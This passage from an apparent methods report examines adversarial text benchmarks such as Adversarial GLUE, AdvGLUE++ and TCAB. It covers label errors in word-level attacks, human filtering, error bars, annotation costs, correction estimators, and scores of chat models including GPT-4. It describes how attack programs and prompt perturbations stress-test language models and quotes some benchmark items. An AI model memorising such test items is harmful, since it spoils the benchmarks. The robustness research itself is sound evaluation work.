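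A strict threshold discards good attacks along with bad ones, and preserving the whole meaning is usually harder than preserving the label. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that nearly all of TextFooler's original successes were invalid. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen attempts, which include both good and bad attacks. One changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which arguably removes the criticism. Another changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which hardly changes the verdict. The tightened attack failed on both reviews.

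Adding text avoids many of these problems, because every original word stays in place. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*, put a new sentence before or after the original. In one example, adding a line about chickens walking around changed a classifier's rating of a review from "most negative" to "most positive", even though the review still ended by calling the place awful. For question answering, they required the added sentence to share no words with the sentence containing the answer, to guard against contradiction. They concluded from human studies that the additions barely affected readers' judgment.

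Adversarial GLUE instead used T3 to rewrite the sentences themselves. Kappa on the resulting candidates was only 0.07 to 0.33 before the human filter, so the favourable result for added sentences doesn't extend to the T3 items in Adversarial GLUE.

### Errors that five readers leave behind

Human checking removes many bad attacks, but some get through. In the clearest published case, the two questions about learning mixed martial arts apparently ended up with the same age but kept the label "not equivalent". Another published item began as a complaint that a clever idea is "far less funny than the original" film, which BERT-ATTACK changed to "far smaller funny than the original". A reader can guess that the reviewer was disappointed, but without "less" the sentence no longer states the criticism.

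Such items can pass because the four-of-five rule is applied to a poor pool of candidates. A toss-up, on which each reader is equally likely to choose either label, has a 19% chance of passing. Few would get through if toss-ups were rare, but agreement between readers on QNLI was low before the human filter (kappa of 0.11).

A simple model shows how much luck could matter on QNLI. If one candidate in seven were so clear that readers always confirmed its label, and the other six were toss-ups, readers would confirm the label on 30% of candidates, agree on the opposite label on 16% and split on 54%. The actual shares for word-level attacks were 30%, 18% and 52% (all computed). Just over half of the items that passed would then be toss-ups. Real candidates surely range from clear to hopeless, so the model doesn't give an error rate, but it does show that the published votes are compatible with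 many ambiguous items on this task.

The problem should be much smaller for misspelled film reviews, where readers confirmed 78% of TextBugger's candidates (computed). When more of the candidates are valid, a smaller share of the items that pass the check do so by luck. The quality of a human-checked set therefore depends on the programs that generated its candidates.

The human accuracy that Wang and colleagues report can't be used to detect these errors, because the filter guarantees an expected score of at least 80%, even for a set made up entirely of ambiguous items that passed by chance. Scores for a few individual attack programs are lower, including 50% for AdvFever on SST-2, but each score depends on randomly drawn annotators and can fall below 80% when few items pass the filter.

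An independent check would need new readers. A toss-up that passed the first panel would have a 19% chance of passing a second panel of five, so the second panel would remove most toss-ups, along with some sound items. An expert review of a few hundred Adversarial GLUE items, like the one for Adversarial NLI, would estimate the benchmark's rate of label errors. It could include items from the third of the test set that skipped the five-reader filter.

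## Sampling error, label error and cost compared

The effect of a few wrong labels depends on how uncertain the score already is. A benchmark score can be inaccurate because the test happened to contain items that suited the model (sampling error) or because some recorded answers are wrong (label error).

### How precise a small test is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from an endless pool of similar ones. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error of its score is

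SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

About 95% of the time, the score is within 1.96 standard errors of the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The table gives this margin of error, in percentage points, for a model that gets half the items right, the accuracy at which the margin is widest. All figures in the table are computed, and the last column assumes that the two models answered separate samples.

| Items | Number | Margin for one model | Margin for the difference between two models |
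|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK items in QQP | 17 | ±23.8 | ±33.6 |
| RTE | 304 | ±5.6 | ±7.9 |
| QQP | 422 | ±4.8 | ±6.7 |
| QNLI | 968 | ±3.1 | ±4.5 |
| SST-2 | 1,420 | ±2.6 | ±3.7 |
| MNLI | 1,864 | ±2.3 | ±3.2 |
| All attacks in TCAB | 1,504,607 | ±0.08 | ±0.11 |

QQP has only 17 BERT-ATTACK items, so a single answer changes accuracy by almost 6 points, and a model that scores around 50% could have a true accuracy from 26% to 74%. Wang and colleagues weighted the five tasks equally when they averaged scores for each kind of attack, so these 17 items count as much as the 114 BERT-ATTACK items in MNLI. The average has a margin of error of about 7 points (computed), which is too wide to show small differences between attacks on a single model.

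On the full RTE task, DeBERTa scored 78.95% and ALBERT 73.03%, a difference of 18 items out of 304. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 3.5 points here and gives a margin of 6.8 points. DeBERTa's lead of 5.9 points is within that margin.

The overall scores, 60.86 for DeBERTa and 59.22 for ALBERT, also differ by less than the margin of error for their difference, which is about 2.3 points if every task's score is treated as a plain accuracy. Because each task counts equally, RTE and QQP contribute about two-thirds of the noise in DeBERTa's average with only 15% of the test items (both figures computed). Adding items to those two tasks would have improved the precision of the ranking far more than adding the same number to MNLI.

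### What a paired test adds

These margins are too wide in one respect, because both models answered the same items. If the draw happened to include many hard items, both scores fell together and the difference between them changed little. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe McNemar's test as the standard way to use this. It ignores the items on which the models were both right or both wrong and looks at the rest:

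χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b is the number of items that only the first model got right, and c is the number that only the second got right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

For DeBERTa and ALBERT on RTE, b − c is 18, so χ² is 324 ÷ (b + c). The lead is significant if b + c, the number of items that exactly one model got right, is 84 or less. If the models' errors were independent, b + c would be expected to be about 111, and the lead would not be significant (both figures computed). Models trained on similar text tend to get the same items wrong, so the actual number could well be under 84. The published totals aren't enough to determine whether the lead is significant, because they don't show which items each model got right.

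Ranking ten models also means comparing 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, about two pairs per task would still differ significantly by chance.

Planning a test requires the reverse calculation, which gives the probability that the test will detect a true difference of a given size. This probability is the test's statistical power, and researchers usually want it to be at least 80%. Card and colleagues estimated the smallest improvement detectable with that power on each of the original GLUE test sets. For SST-2, with 1,821 items, it was 1.02 points, while the published improvements averaged 0.57. For QQP, with 390,965 items, it was 0.11 points. The sets in Adversarial GLUE are smaller, and models disagree more on them. If two models disagree on a quarter of RTE's 304 adversarial items, the true difference must be at least about 8 points for the test to have 80% power (computed).

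Low power also distorts significant results. Suppose one model is actually 3 points better, but only observed gaps of 6 points or more are significant. Any significant result in its favour then overstates the improvement at least twofold. Card and colleagues warn about this exaggeration and about significant results that favour the worse model.

Miller suggests that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions. In his example, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions, but his stated inputs give 727, because the variance of the difference should be 1/12 rather than the 1/9 he uses. Both numbers assume that each question's score is the probability that the model answers correctly. If answers are instead marked right or wrong and the models disagree on a quarter of them, the test needs about 2,200 questions (computed), more than any single task in Adversarial GLUE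 has.

If the tested model's answers vary between attempts, a small checked set can give a more precise score without more human labour. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results. If the questions range evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right, asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times cuts it in half. Repetition can't remove more than two-thirds of the variance in that case, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

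### What wrong labels do to a score

Take a task with two possible answers. Let a be the model's true accuracy and e the share of items with a wrong label, and suppose the model is equally good on both sorts of item. On a correctly labelled item, it gets credit when it is right. On a wrongly labelled one, it gets credit only when it is wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1)

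The bias, e(2a − 1), does not depend on the number of items, so a larger set with the same error rate has the same bias. It is zero for a model that guesses at random and grows steadily as models improve.

A natural value of e for an unchecked set is 0.324, the share of audited attacks in TCAB that no longer matched their label. Asthana and colleagues built the collection to study attack detection, so the table shows what would happen if someone used such a collection to measure robustness. The last column gives the number of correctly labelled items whose typical (root-mean-square) error equals the bias of an unchecked set of unlimited size. These numbers are all computed by setting a(1 − a) ÷ n equal to the square of the bias.

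| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Bias | Equivalent number of correctly labelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53.5% | 6.5 points | 57 |
| 70% | 57.0% | 13.0 points | 13 |
| 80% | 60.6% | 19.4 points | 4 |
| 90% | 64.1% | 25.9 points | 1 or 2 |
| 100% | 67.6% | 32.4 points | 1 |

If a model's true accuracy is 60%, testing it on 57 sound items measures that accuracy as well as testing it on any number of unchecked ones. A perfect model would score 67.6% on the unchecked items, and a reader who didn't know that some labels were wrong would conclude that it failed on about a third of the attacks.

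Large unchecked sets do better at ranking models. Wrong labels shrink every difference by the same factor, 1 − 2e, or 0.352 here, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 3.5. With 1.5 million items, even a 3.5-point gap is far larger than the sampling error. This is the best argument for using such a set to compare models, but it depends on each model being equally good on valid and invalid items.

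That assumption can easily fail. Suppose one model is right on 70% of the valid items and 70% of the invalid ones, where the altered word has changed the correct answer. Its measured accuracy is 57%. A second model tends to ignore the altered word, and is right on only 60% of the valid items and 40% of the invalid ones. Its measured accuracy is 0.676 × 0.6 + 0.324 × 0.6, or 60%. It outranks the better model because, on invalid items, it more often gives the answer that was correct before the attack, which is still the label. A larger test set would not reverse the order.

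The value of e is also debatable. Because of how the audit scored middle ratings, the 32.4% includes some texts that became neutral or unreadable without reversing. If a model's answer matches the recorded label on half of such texts, each one lowers measured accuracy half as much as a reversed label does. With equal numbers of reversed and unclear texts, a model with 60% true accuracy would score 55.1% instead of 53.5% (computed). If the true share of reversed labels is 22%, as the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues implies, a perfect model would score 78%. On tasks with three possible answers, the bias is larger for any imperfect model, because a wrong answer matches the wrong label only some of the time.

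Label errors also bias scores on human-checked sets, though less. Nobody has measured the label error rate of Adversarial GLUE, but suppose it is 5%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would then score one point too low, which is less than the standard error of any set with fewer than 2,400 items. A model at 90% would score four points too low, which is more than the standard error of any set with more than 56 items (both set sizes are calculated). The builders of a test for models near 60% could therefore sensibly spend their money on more items, but once models reach 90%, rechecking the existing labels is worth more.

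### Many attacks on one text

The standard error formula assumes independent items, and attacks on the same source text aren't independent. If a film review is confusing to begin with, a model will probably misjudge the misspelled version and the reworded one as well. Miller adjusts the standard error for this by adding a term for every pair of items in the same group, or cluster:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1 ÷ n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

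Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items from the same cluster, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs, counted in both orders. When a model tends to get both items right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If every cluster has m items and their scores have correlation ρ, the formula reduces to a simple rule for the number of independent items that would be equally informative:

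effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Every item counts in full when ρ = 0, but when ρ = 1 each source text counts once, however many versions of it the set contains.

Adjusting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test with many questions about numbers, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Miller found that the adjustment tripled the standard error for an Anthropic model, which makes the set about as informative as 1,000 independent questions (computed). MGSM is a closer parallel to repeated attacks because it has the same 250 mathematics problems in each of ten languages. The adjustment raised its standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so its 2,500 questions were about as informative as 700 independent ones.

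In TCAB, all twelve attack programs often succeeded on the same news comment, and they attacked three models, so up to 36 attacks can share a source text. If every text had twelve versions whose scores correlated as strongly as those of MGSM's translations (about 0.28), the 1.5 million attacks would be equivalent to roughly 365,000 independent ones (both figures computed for this report). That is still plenty, so for a set this size, clustering matters much less than label error.

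Clustering matters more for a small set. The 1,262 altered film reviews in Adversarial GLUE come from at most about 785 originals. If the model got either all versions of a review right or all of them wrong, the margin of error on that part of the test would be at least 27% wider than the simple formula gives (computed). RTE's 304 items come from at most about 249 originals, and probably fewer, since some texts are much easier to attack than others. A careful comparison of two models would therefore use Miller's clustered formula for item-by-item differences between their scores.

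### What checking costs

The audit of TCAB cost $3,200 for 5,581 attacks, or about 57 cents each. At that rate, checking all 1,504,607 attacks would cost about $860,000 (computed). Asthana and colleagues paid 10 cents for each rating of a short text and 20 cents for each rating of a long film review, aiming for at least $15 an hour.

Wang and colleagues don't report a total cost for Adversarial GLUE, but their pay rates allow an estimate. In the training phase, workers earned $0.40 to $1.00 per batch of 20 items, depending on the task. The main filtering work paid "twice as much" and used batches of ten. The table assumes that the doubling applied to the batch, that five workers read every candidate, and that attacks on syntax passed at the same rates as word-level attacks. The last column is calculated by dividing the cost of five judgements by the share of candidates that passed.

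| Task | Pay per judgement | Candidates that passed | Cost per item kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | $0.08 | 47% | $0.86 |
| QQP | $0.10 | 32% | $1.54 |
| RTE | $0.20 | 42% | $2.37 |
| QNLI | $0.20 | 30% | $3.32 |
| MNLI | $0.20 | 29% | $3.41 |

For the 3,218 test items that went through the filter, this comes to about $7,600, or $2.37 each. If "twice as much" meant twice the pay per item, every cost halves and the total is about $3,800. Neither figure includes platform fees, the workers' training, the researchers' time or the public development set.

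Much of the cost of a checked set comes from rejected candidates. An MNLI judgement cost two and a half times as much as an SST-2 judgement, but a finished MNLI item cost about four times as much as a finished SST-2 item because fewer MNLI candidates passed. An attack program that damages fewer labels therefore lowers the cost of a checked set, even if the workers' pay stays the same.

By these estimates, a university team could afford a checked test set of a few thousand items. The TCAB audit amounts to such a set, since about 3,770 of the attacks it checked kept their label (computed), more than the number of Adversarial GLUE test items that five people had read. However, the audit used a looser majority rule than Adversarial GLUE, and its ratings were noisier.

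Returns fall quickly after that, because halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. For a model at 60%, a margin of 2 points takes about 2,300 independent checked items, or $1,300 at the audit's price. A margin of 1 point takes about 9,200 items and $5,300 (both computed). Checking everything would cost $860,000 and give more precision than most comparisons need, although it would also allow close study of each attack on each dataset.

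### Correcting a large set from a checked sample

A middle course is to have people check a random sample and use what they find to correct the score on the whole collection. The simplest correction turns the label-error formula around:

a = (measured accuracy − e) ÷ (1 − 2e)

Correcting a measured 53.5% with e = 0.324 recovers the true 60%. This correction is a special case of an estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common something is from an imperfect test. Researchers now use the estimator when a language model does the scoring. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general form, which allows different error rates for truly right and truly wrong answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to allocate human checks that narrows it.

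The correction is fragile when labels are poor. Dividing by 0.352 almost triples any error in the measured score, and the result also depends heavily on e. If e is 32.4%, a measured accuracy of 64.1% corrects to 90%, and a measured 70% corrects to 107%. If e is 22%, the same 64.1% corrects to only 75% (all computed). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes how intervals can widen sharply as the denominator gets small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) provides a practical example, using the correction to estimate how often language models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. On one film catalogue, the correction relied on only three human-checked examples of such items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

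Adding more unchecked items doesn't improve a poor estimate of e. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) separates the uncertainty of a corrected score into a part from the automated judgements and a part from the human-checked sample. Only the automated part shrinks as the collection grows. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, estimating e from 5,581 checked attacks would leave a margin of 2.8 points even with unlimited unchecked attacks. Scoring the model directly against the readers' labels on those same 5,581 texts would give a margin of 0.8 points, so in this case using the 1.5 million unchecked attacks would make the result less precise. Both margins are computed, and they assume that the readers are correct and the texts are independent.

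Prediction-powered inference makes better use of both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to combine a few careful measurements with many machine predictions of unknown quality. For a test set, the careful measurement is whether the model's answer matches the readers' label, and the cheap one is whether it matches the recorded label. The corrected score is

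readers' score on the sample + λ × (cheap score on the rest − cheap score on the sample)

Suppose a model matches the readers on 60% of the checked texts. It matches the recorded label on 52% of those texts and on 53.5% of the unchecked ones. The checked sample was apparently slightly harder than the collection, so the estimate should rise a little, to 60.5% with λ = 0.34.

The weight λ sets how much the automated scores count in the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the automated scores are biased, because a constant bias cancels in the subtraction. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, and its theory and experiments indicate that the resulting estimate is essentially never worse than one from the checked sample alone.

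The method saves more checking when unchecked scores track checked scores more closely. If ρ is the correlation between them, an unlimited supply of unchecked items makes each checked item worth 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) checked items used alone. The table applies this formula to 500 checked items, again assuming equal skill on all items (all values computed).

| Wrong labels in the collection | Worth of 500 checked items, model at 60% | Worth of 500 checked items, model at 90% |
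|---|---|---|
| 32.4% | 568 | 525 |
| 10% | 1,353 | 820 |
| 5% | 2,546 | 1,267 |

The huge collection adds almost nothing to the checked sample when a third of its labels are wrong, but makes the sample two and a half to five times as valuable when only 5% are wrong. Sampling and correcting therefore works best for attacks that rarely make the label wrong, such as misspellings, and helps little with the sentiment attacks in TCAB.

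Human labels are easier to reuse across models in benchmarks with fixed answers than in tests that ask for free text. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the prediction-powered correction depends on the tested model's responses, while the Rogan–Gladen error rates could in principle carry over to other models. People would have to judge each new model's answers in a free-text test, but in a classification test they label the texts once, and a program can compare any later model's answers with those labels. Researchers can therefore use the same sample for every model without assuming that all of them are equally good on valid and invalid items.

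The checked sample must be random. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that every method they tried gave biased estimates when the chance of having a label depended on the missing values. The verified items in Adversarial GLUE had to fool three models and pass two more filters, so they cannot correct the score on an unfiltered collection. The TCAB audit drew items at random within each combination of program, model and dataset, so its sample would work after reweighting to match the full collection. Song and colleagues also found that reusing training data in the correction produces intervals that are too narrow, so the checked items must exclude any that the tested model has learned from.

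Readers who check altered texts should not see the recorded label before they choose their own. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the automated verdict, which may have made people more likely to agree with it.

Correcting the labels also changes what the test measures. Once a reader has relabelled "The acting is enthusiastic" as positive, it is an ordinary positive review, and a model that classifies it correctly has not resisted an attack. A robustness score should therefore cover only valid examples. The corrected estimate is the share of items that are both valid and correctly answered, divided by the share that are valid, and each share has its own error.

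Clustering also affects the uncertainty of the corrected estimate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a classifier to judge whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar, accounts for this by simulation. Each simulation redraws 82 papers at random with replacement, recomputes the share of similar pairs, redraws the classifier's two error rates to reflect the small checked sample, and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. Repeating this 10,000 times gives a range of plausible values for the corrected share. For text attacks, the same procedure would redraw source texts together with all their altered versions.

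## How later language models score on Adversarial GLUE and its successors

The models tested in 2021 had learned each task from thousands of labelled examples. Chat models can attempt the same tasks without that training, so a researcher only has to write an instruction, add the test sentence and read the reply. This makes Adversarial GLUE easy to run on new models, but the wording of the instruction also affects the score.

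### The first tests of ChatGPT

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested the 13 February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The Adversarial GLUE test set was still not public, so the paper used 576 of the 738 public development items, leaving out the mismatched MNLI items. It also used the 1,200 test items from round 3 of ANLI. The prompts listed the possible answers and gave no examples.

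The team reports "attack success rates", but the numbers match plain error rates. For example, ChatGPT's 39.9% on SST-2 is 59 wrong answers out of 148. The table converts these rates to accuracy.

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60.1 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 44.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.4 | 44.9 | 55.4 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 37.1 |
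| text-davinci-002 | 54.0 | 71.8 | 45.4 | 54.7 | 64.2 | 31.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 59.5 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 31.4 |
| BLOOM | 51.3 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 33.5 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

ChatGPT beat every other model on every task. On the ANLI round it was tested on, ChatGPT only matched the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained in 2019, which scored 44.4%.

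The low scores at the bottom of the table probably have little to do with attacks. BLOOM and GPT-J have identical error rates on all six sets, as they would if both gave the same label to every item in a set. Flan-T5 matches them on QQP, QNLI and RTE. These models may have failed to follow the prompt, but the team doesn't report scores on the unaltered texts, which would show whether they did.

Some of ChatGPT's errors are also debatable. One SST-2 item, "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor", is labeled "positive". ChatGPT answered "negative", but nothing in the sentence indicates whether the film is good.

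### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the hidden test set

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), whose lead author had also led the work on Adversarial GLUE, tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the full test set with three prompts. The first was short, the second described the task more fully, and the third also warned the model about typos, grammar errors and swapped synonyms and told it to ignore them. Any answer outside the permitted list counted as wrong.

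The averages below count MNLI's matched and mismatched halves as separate tasks, so they differ slightly from leaderboard scores. The drops are computed from the two averages.

| Model and prompt | Unaltered | Adversarial | Drop | Adversarial QQP | Answers outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, short | 87.6 | 78.2 | 9.4 | 92.2 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4, fuller | 83.7 | 74.8 | 9.0 | 83.4 | 1.2% |
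| GPT-4, warning | 88.3 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 88.9 | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5, short | 79.1 | 67.4 | 11.8 | 82.0 | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5, fuller | 74.2 | 63.2 | 11.0 | 56.2 | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5, warning | 78.5 | 64.1 | 14.4 | 73.0 | 9.8% |
| Best leaderboard model | 92.7 | 65.8 | 26.9 | 69.7 | not given |

GPT-4 scored about 12 points higher than the best fine-tuned model on adversarial items but lower on unaltered ones. Its score dropped less from unaltered to adversarial items, mostly because it did better on the adversarial items and partly because it did worse on the unaltered ones.

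Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of prompt had no significant influence on robustness. That is fair for the averages, which moved by about four points, but scores on individual tasks moved much more. With the fuller prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 26 points lower on adversarial QQP items and 24 points lower on unaltered ones, so most of the loss came from the instruction and very little from the attack. Readers can't separate the two effects when a test reports only the adversarial score.

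The warning made GPT-3.5 give answers outside the permitted list on nearly one in ten adversarial items. It often replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear, while GPT-4 sometimes called a review neutral. Both kinds of reply count as errors, though they may be the most accurate responses to a badly damaged sentence.

Some types of attack had lost more of their difficulty than others by the time GPT-4 was tested. In 2021 an average model got almost half of the items with TextBugger's misspellings wrong. GPT-4 got only 9.4% of them wrong, less than its average of 12.4% on unaltered text, presumably in part because the five-reader filter had removed the ambiguous items. Its error rate was 19.8% across all five word-level programs, 33% to 37% on the distraction items, and 37% on the ANLI items.

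As in 2021, most of the harder groups had not gone through the five-reader filter. Human-crafted items were no longer harder on average than word-level ones, but that average includes AdvSQuAD, where the correct answer is always "not answered" and GPT-4 made no errors. Without AdvSQuAD, the human-crafted error rate rises from 19.6% to 26.1% (computed).

### AdvGLUE++, an automated counterpart

GPT-4 might have scored well only because attacks on BERT-type models don't work on GPT-type models. To check, Wang, Chen and colleagues built a second set, AdvGLUE++, by attacking three open chat models. Alpaca-7B was trained on instructions and answers generated by GPT-3.5, Vicuna-13B was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and StableVicuna-13B was a version of Vicuna trained further with human feedback.

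The team took source texts from the same GLUE development sets and used the five word-level programs that *DecodingTrust* lists for Adversarial GLUE. *DecodingTrust* lists SemAttack as one of the five, where the 2021 paper listed CompAttack. A chat model has no final layer that scores a fixed list of labels, so the team changed the programs' objective to use the probability that the model gave to each candidate answer after the prompt.

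The main text does not describe a panel of readers like the one used for Adversarial GLUE, so the two sets are the closest available comparison between a human-checked set and an automated one on the same tasks. Each cell below gives GPT-4's accuracy, then GPT-3.5's.

| Task | Adversarial GLUE | AdvGLUE++ (Alpaca) | AdvGLUE++ (Vicuna) | AdvGLUE++ (StableVicuna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69.9 / 62.6 | 77.2 / 64.9 | 84.6 / 72.9 | 78.6 / 70.6 |
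| QQP | 92.2 / 82.0 | 23.1 / 24.6 | 68.8 / 70.6 | 51.0 / 56.4 |
| MNLI, matched | 70.0 / 57.7 | 65.7 / 53.4 | 47.4 / 22.9 | 71.4 / 62.6 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 68.0 / 53.0 | 61.7 / 52.0 | 31.5 / 19.7 | 61.9 / 52.9 |
| QNLI | 80.2 / 67.0 | 57.5 / 54.2 | 76.4 / 71.1 | 65.4 / 59.6 |
| RTE | 88.8 / 81.9 | 48.6 / 46.2 | 45.3 / 45.3 | 51.8 / 56.3 |
| Average | 78.2 / 67.4 | 55.6 / 49.2 | 59.0 / 50.4 | 63.3 / 59.7 |

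GPT-4's average was 15 to 23 points lower on AdvGLUE++ than on Adversarial GLUE. The gap is larger without Adversarial GLUE's distraction, syntax and human-crafted items, which have no counterpart in AdvGLUE++. On word-level items alone, GPT-4 was wrong 20% of the time on Adversarial GLUE, but 43%, 47% and 35% of the time on the three parts of AdvGLUE++ (some of these averages were calculated for this report). Wang, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that both GPT models are still vulnerable to strong attacks.

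They may be right, since the surrogates are much closer in design to GPT-4 than BERT is, and all three had learned partly from the output of OpenAI's models, so they could easily share some of GPT-4's mistakes. But wrong labels would have the same effect. If GPT-4 is as accurate on valid AdvGLUE++ items as on the checked word-level ones, and every invalid item has a reversed label, label error rates of 26% to 45% would account for the whole gap (computed by treating every task as having two answers). Those rates are high but believable for unchecked attacks, given that readers rejected more than half of the word-level candidates for Adversarial GLUE.

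The comparison between the two GPT models supports the second explanation on some tasks. On the checked set, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 10 points on QQP and 7 on RTE. On AdvGLUE++, those two tasks give six comparisons, of which GPT-4 won one, tied one and lost four. A more capable model gains nothing on a mislabelled item, and may score lower because it disagrees with the wrong label more often. On QQP items made against Alpaca with SemAttack, GPT-4 was wrong on 89.2% and GPT-3.5 on 88.9%. It would be odd for two models of different ability to have nearly the same accuracy, far below chance, on questions that people find easy. Wrong labels would explain these results better, since swapping a word in one of two duplicate questions often stops them being duplicates.

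This suspicion is stronger for some tasks than for others. On MNLI, GPT-4 kept a lead of 9 to 24 points in all six comparisons. It also kept its lead on SST-2, where it scored higher on AdvGLUE++ than on the checked set, so an automated set is not always harder than a checked one, even when both start from the same reviews.

Some cells also rest on very few items, which can happen even with automated generation if the surrogate model is hard to fool. The paper highlights a 100% success rate against GPT-3.5 for BERT-ATTACK on mismatched MNLI items made against Vicuna. For three other attack programs in the same row, GPT-4's published error rates exactly match 5 wrong out of 13, 13 out of 17 and 9 out of 11 (computed; multiples of these counts would also fit). The corresponding counts for Alpaca are roughly 90 to 170 items per program.

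The comparison can't separate the effect of newer surrogates from that of lighter checking, because both changed at once. Five people could check a few hundred randomly chosen AdvGLUE++ items, and GPT-4's score on the ones that pass would do much to separate the two effects. Researchers still use the set as it is. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tested compressed language models on its SST-2, QQP and MNLI items, on the grounds that the attacks "largely preserve their semantics". It measures robustness as the drop in accuracy from the original texts to the altered ones, which works only if the original labels are still correct for the altered texts.

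### Attacks on the instruction

PromptBench, later renamed PromptRobust, attacks chat models through the prompt, altering the instruction while leaving the test item unchanged. The survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) describes changes to characters, words, sentences or meaning, across eight language tasks. *PromptRobust* (2023) presents these changes as imitations of the typos, synonyms and differences in style that real users might produce, and concludes that the models of the time were not robust enough to them. To save computing, the team tested samples from each dataset.

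If only the instruction is altered, the film review's label stays correct as long as the task is still to judge the review's sentiment, so a validity check has to confirm that the task hasn't changed. One instruction serves many items, so people would have far fewer texts to read than for Adversarial GLUE. But a single instruction that changed the task would invalidate the score on every item used with it.

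In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5 lost 24 points on unaltered QQP items when the researchers gave it a fuller description of the task. This suggests that tests that attack the instruction need an ordinary rewording as a baseline. A drop after an attack means more if it is larger than the drop from the rewording.

### The latest scores

A limited search found no Adversarial GLUE score for any frontier model from 2025 or 2026. GPT-4's scores from 2023 are not a reliable guide to how those models would do.

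In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested eight language models on all three rounds of ANLI, along with the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on it. All except Grok 4.7 answered without working through the problem first.

The last column shows how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived when the researchers deleted every noun:

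R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) ÷ (accuracy on intact text − chance)

| Model | ANLI accuracy, mean of three rounds | R without nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 77.9% | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 26 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% | 23 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% | 25 |
| RoBERTa (trained on ANLI) | 56.1% | 24 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% | 25 |
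| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% | 14 |

The best of these models still missed more than a fifth of the ANLI items, which people had written seven years earlier to fool BERT and RoBERTa. Sung and colleagues found that two of four other human-written sets had stopped being adversarial by 2022, so ANLI has lasted better than their results might suggest.

The table is a poor ranking of the models, though. Grok's score covers only the first 400 items of each task. The seven others might do better if they could reason first. Each task also had only one prompt, and several models tended to favour one answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this tendency by subtracting each answer's average score before picking the highest, which raised OLMo 3 32B from 61.6% to 64.0% (64.0% is computed from its three rounds). Five worked examples in the prompt then raised its round 3 accuracy from 56.8% to 60.8%. The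 newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-4o, from 2024, and no models from Anthropic or Google were included.

The noun test is more informative about the benchmarks. On MNLI, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their advantage when the nouns were deleted, compared with 14% to 29% on ANLI. Many MNLI items contain clues that survive the deletion, such as a "not" or "never" that suggests a contradiction. A simple classifier that saw only the hypotheses got 54.3% right on MNLI but 42% to 43% on ANLI. ANLI's writers were trying to fool a live model, which seems to have removed many of these clues, and the benefit persists with later models.

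### Public items and training data

The first ChatGPT test used the public items, which is the most obvious objection to it, but this made little difference to the average. Over the same five tasks, using only the matched half of MNLI, ChatGPT averaged 70.1% on the public items, and GPT-3.5 averaged 70.2% on the hidden test set with the short prompt (both averages computed). The two model versions were released about two weeks apart. Scores on single tasks differed by up to 10 points, but with only 78 to 148 public items per task, only the MNLI difference is larger than chance would readily explain.

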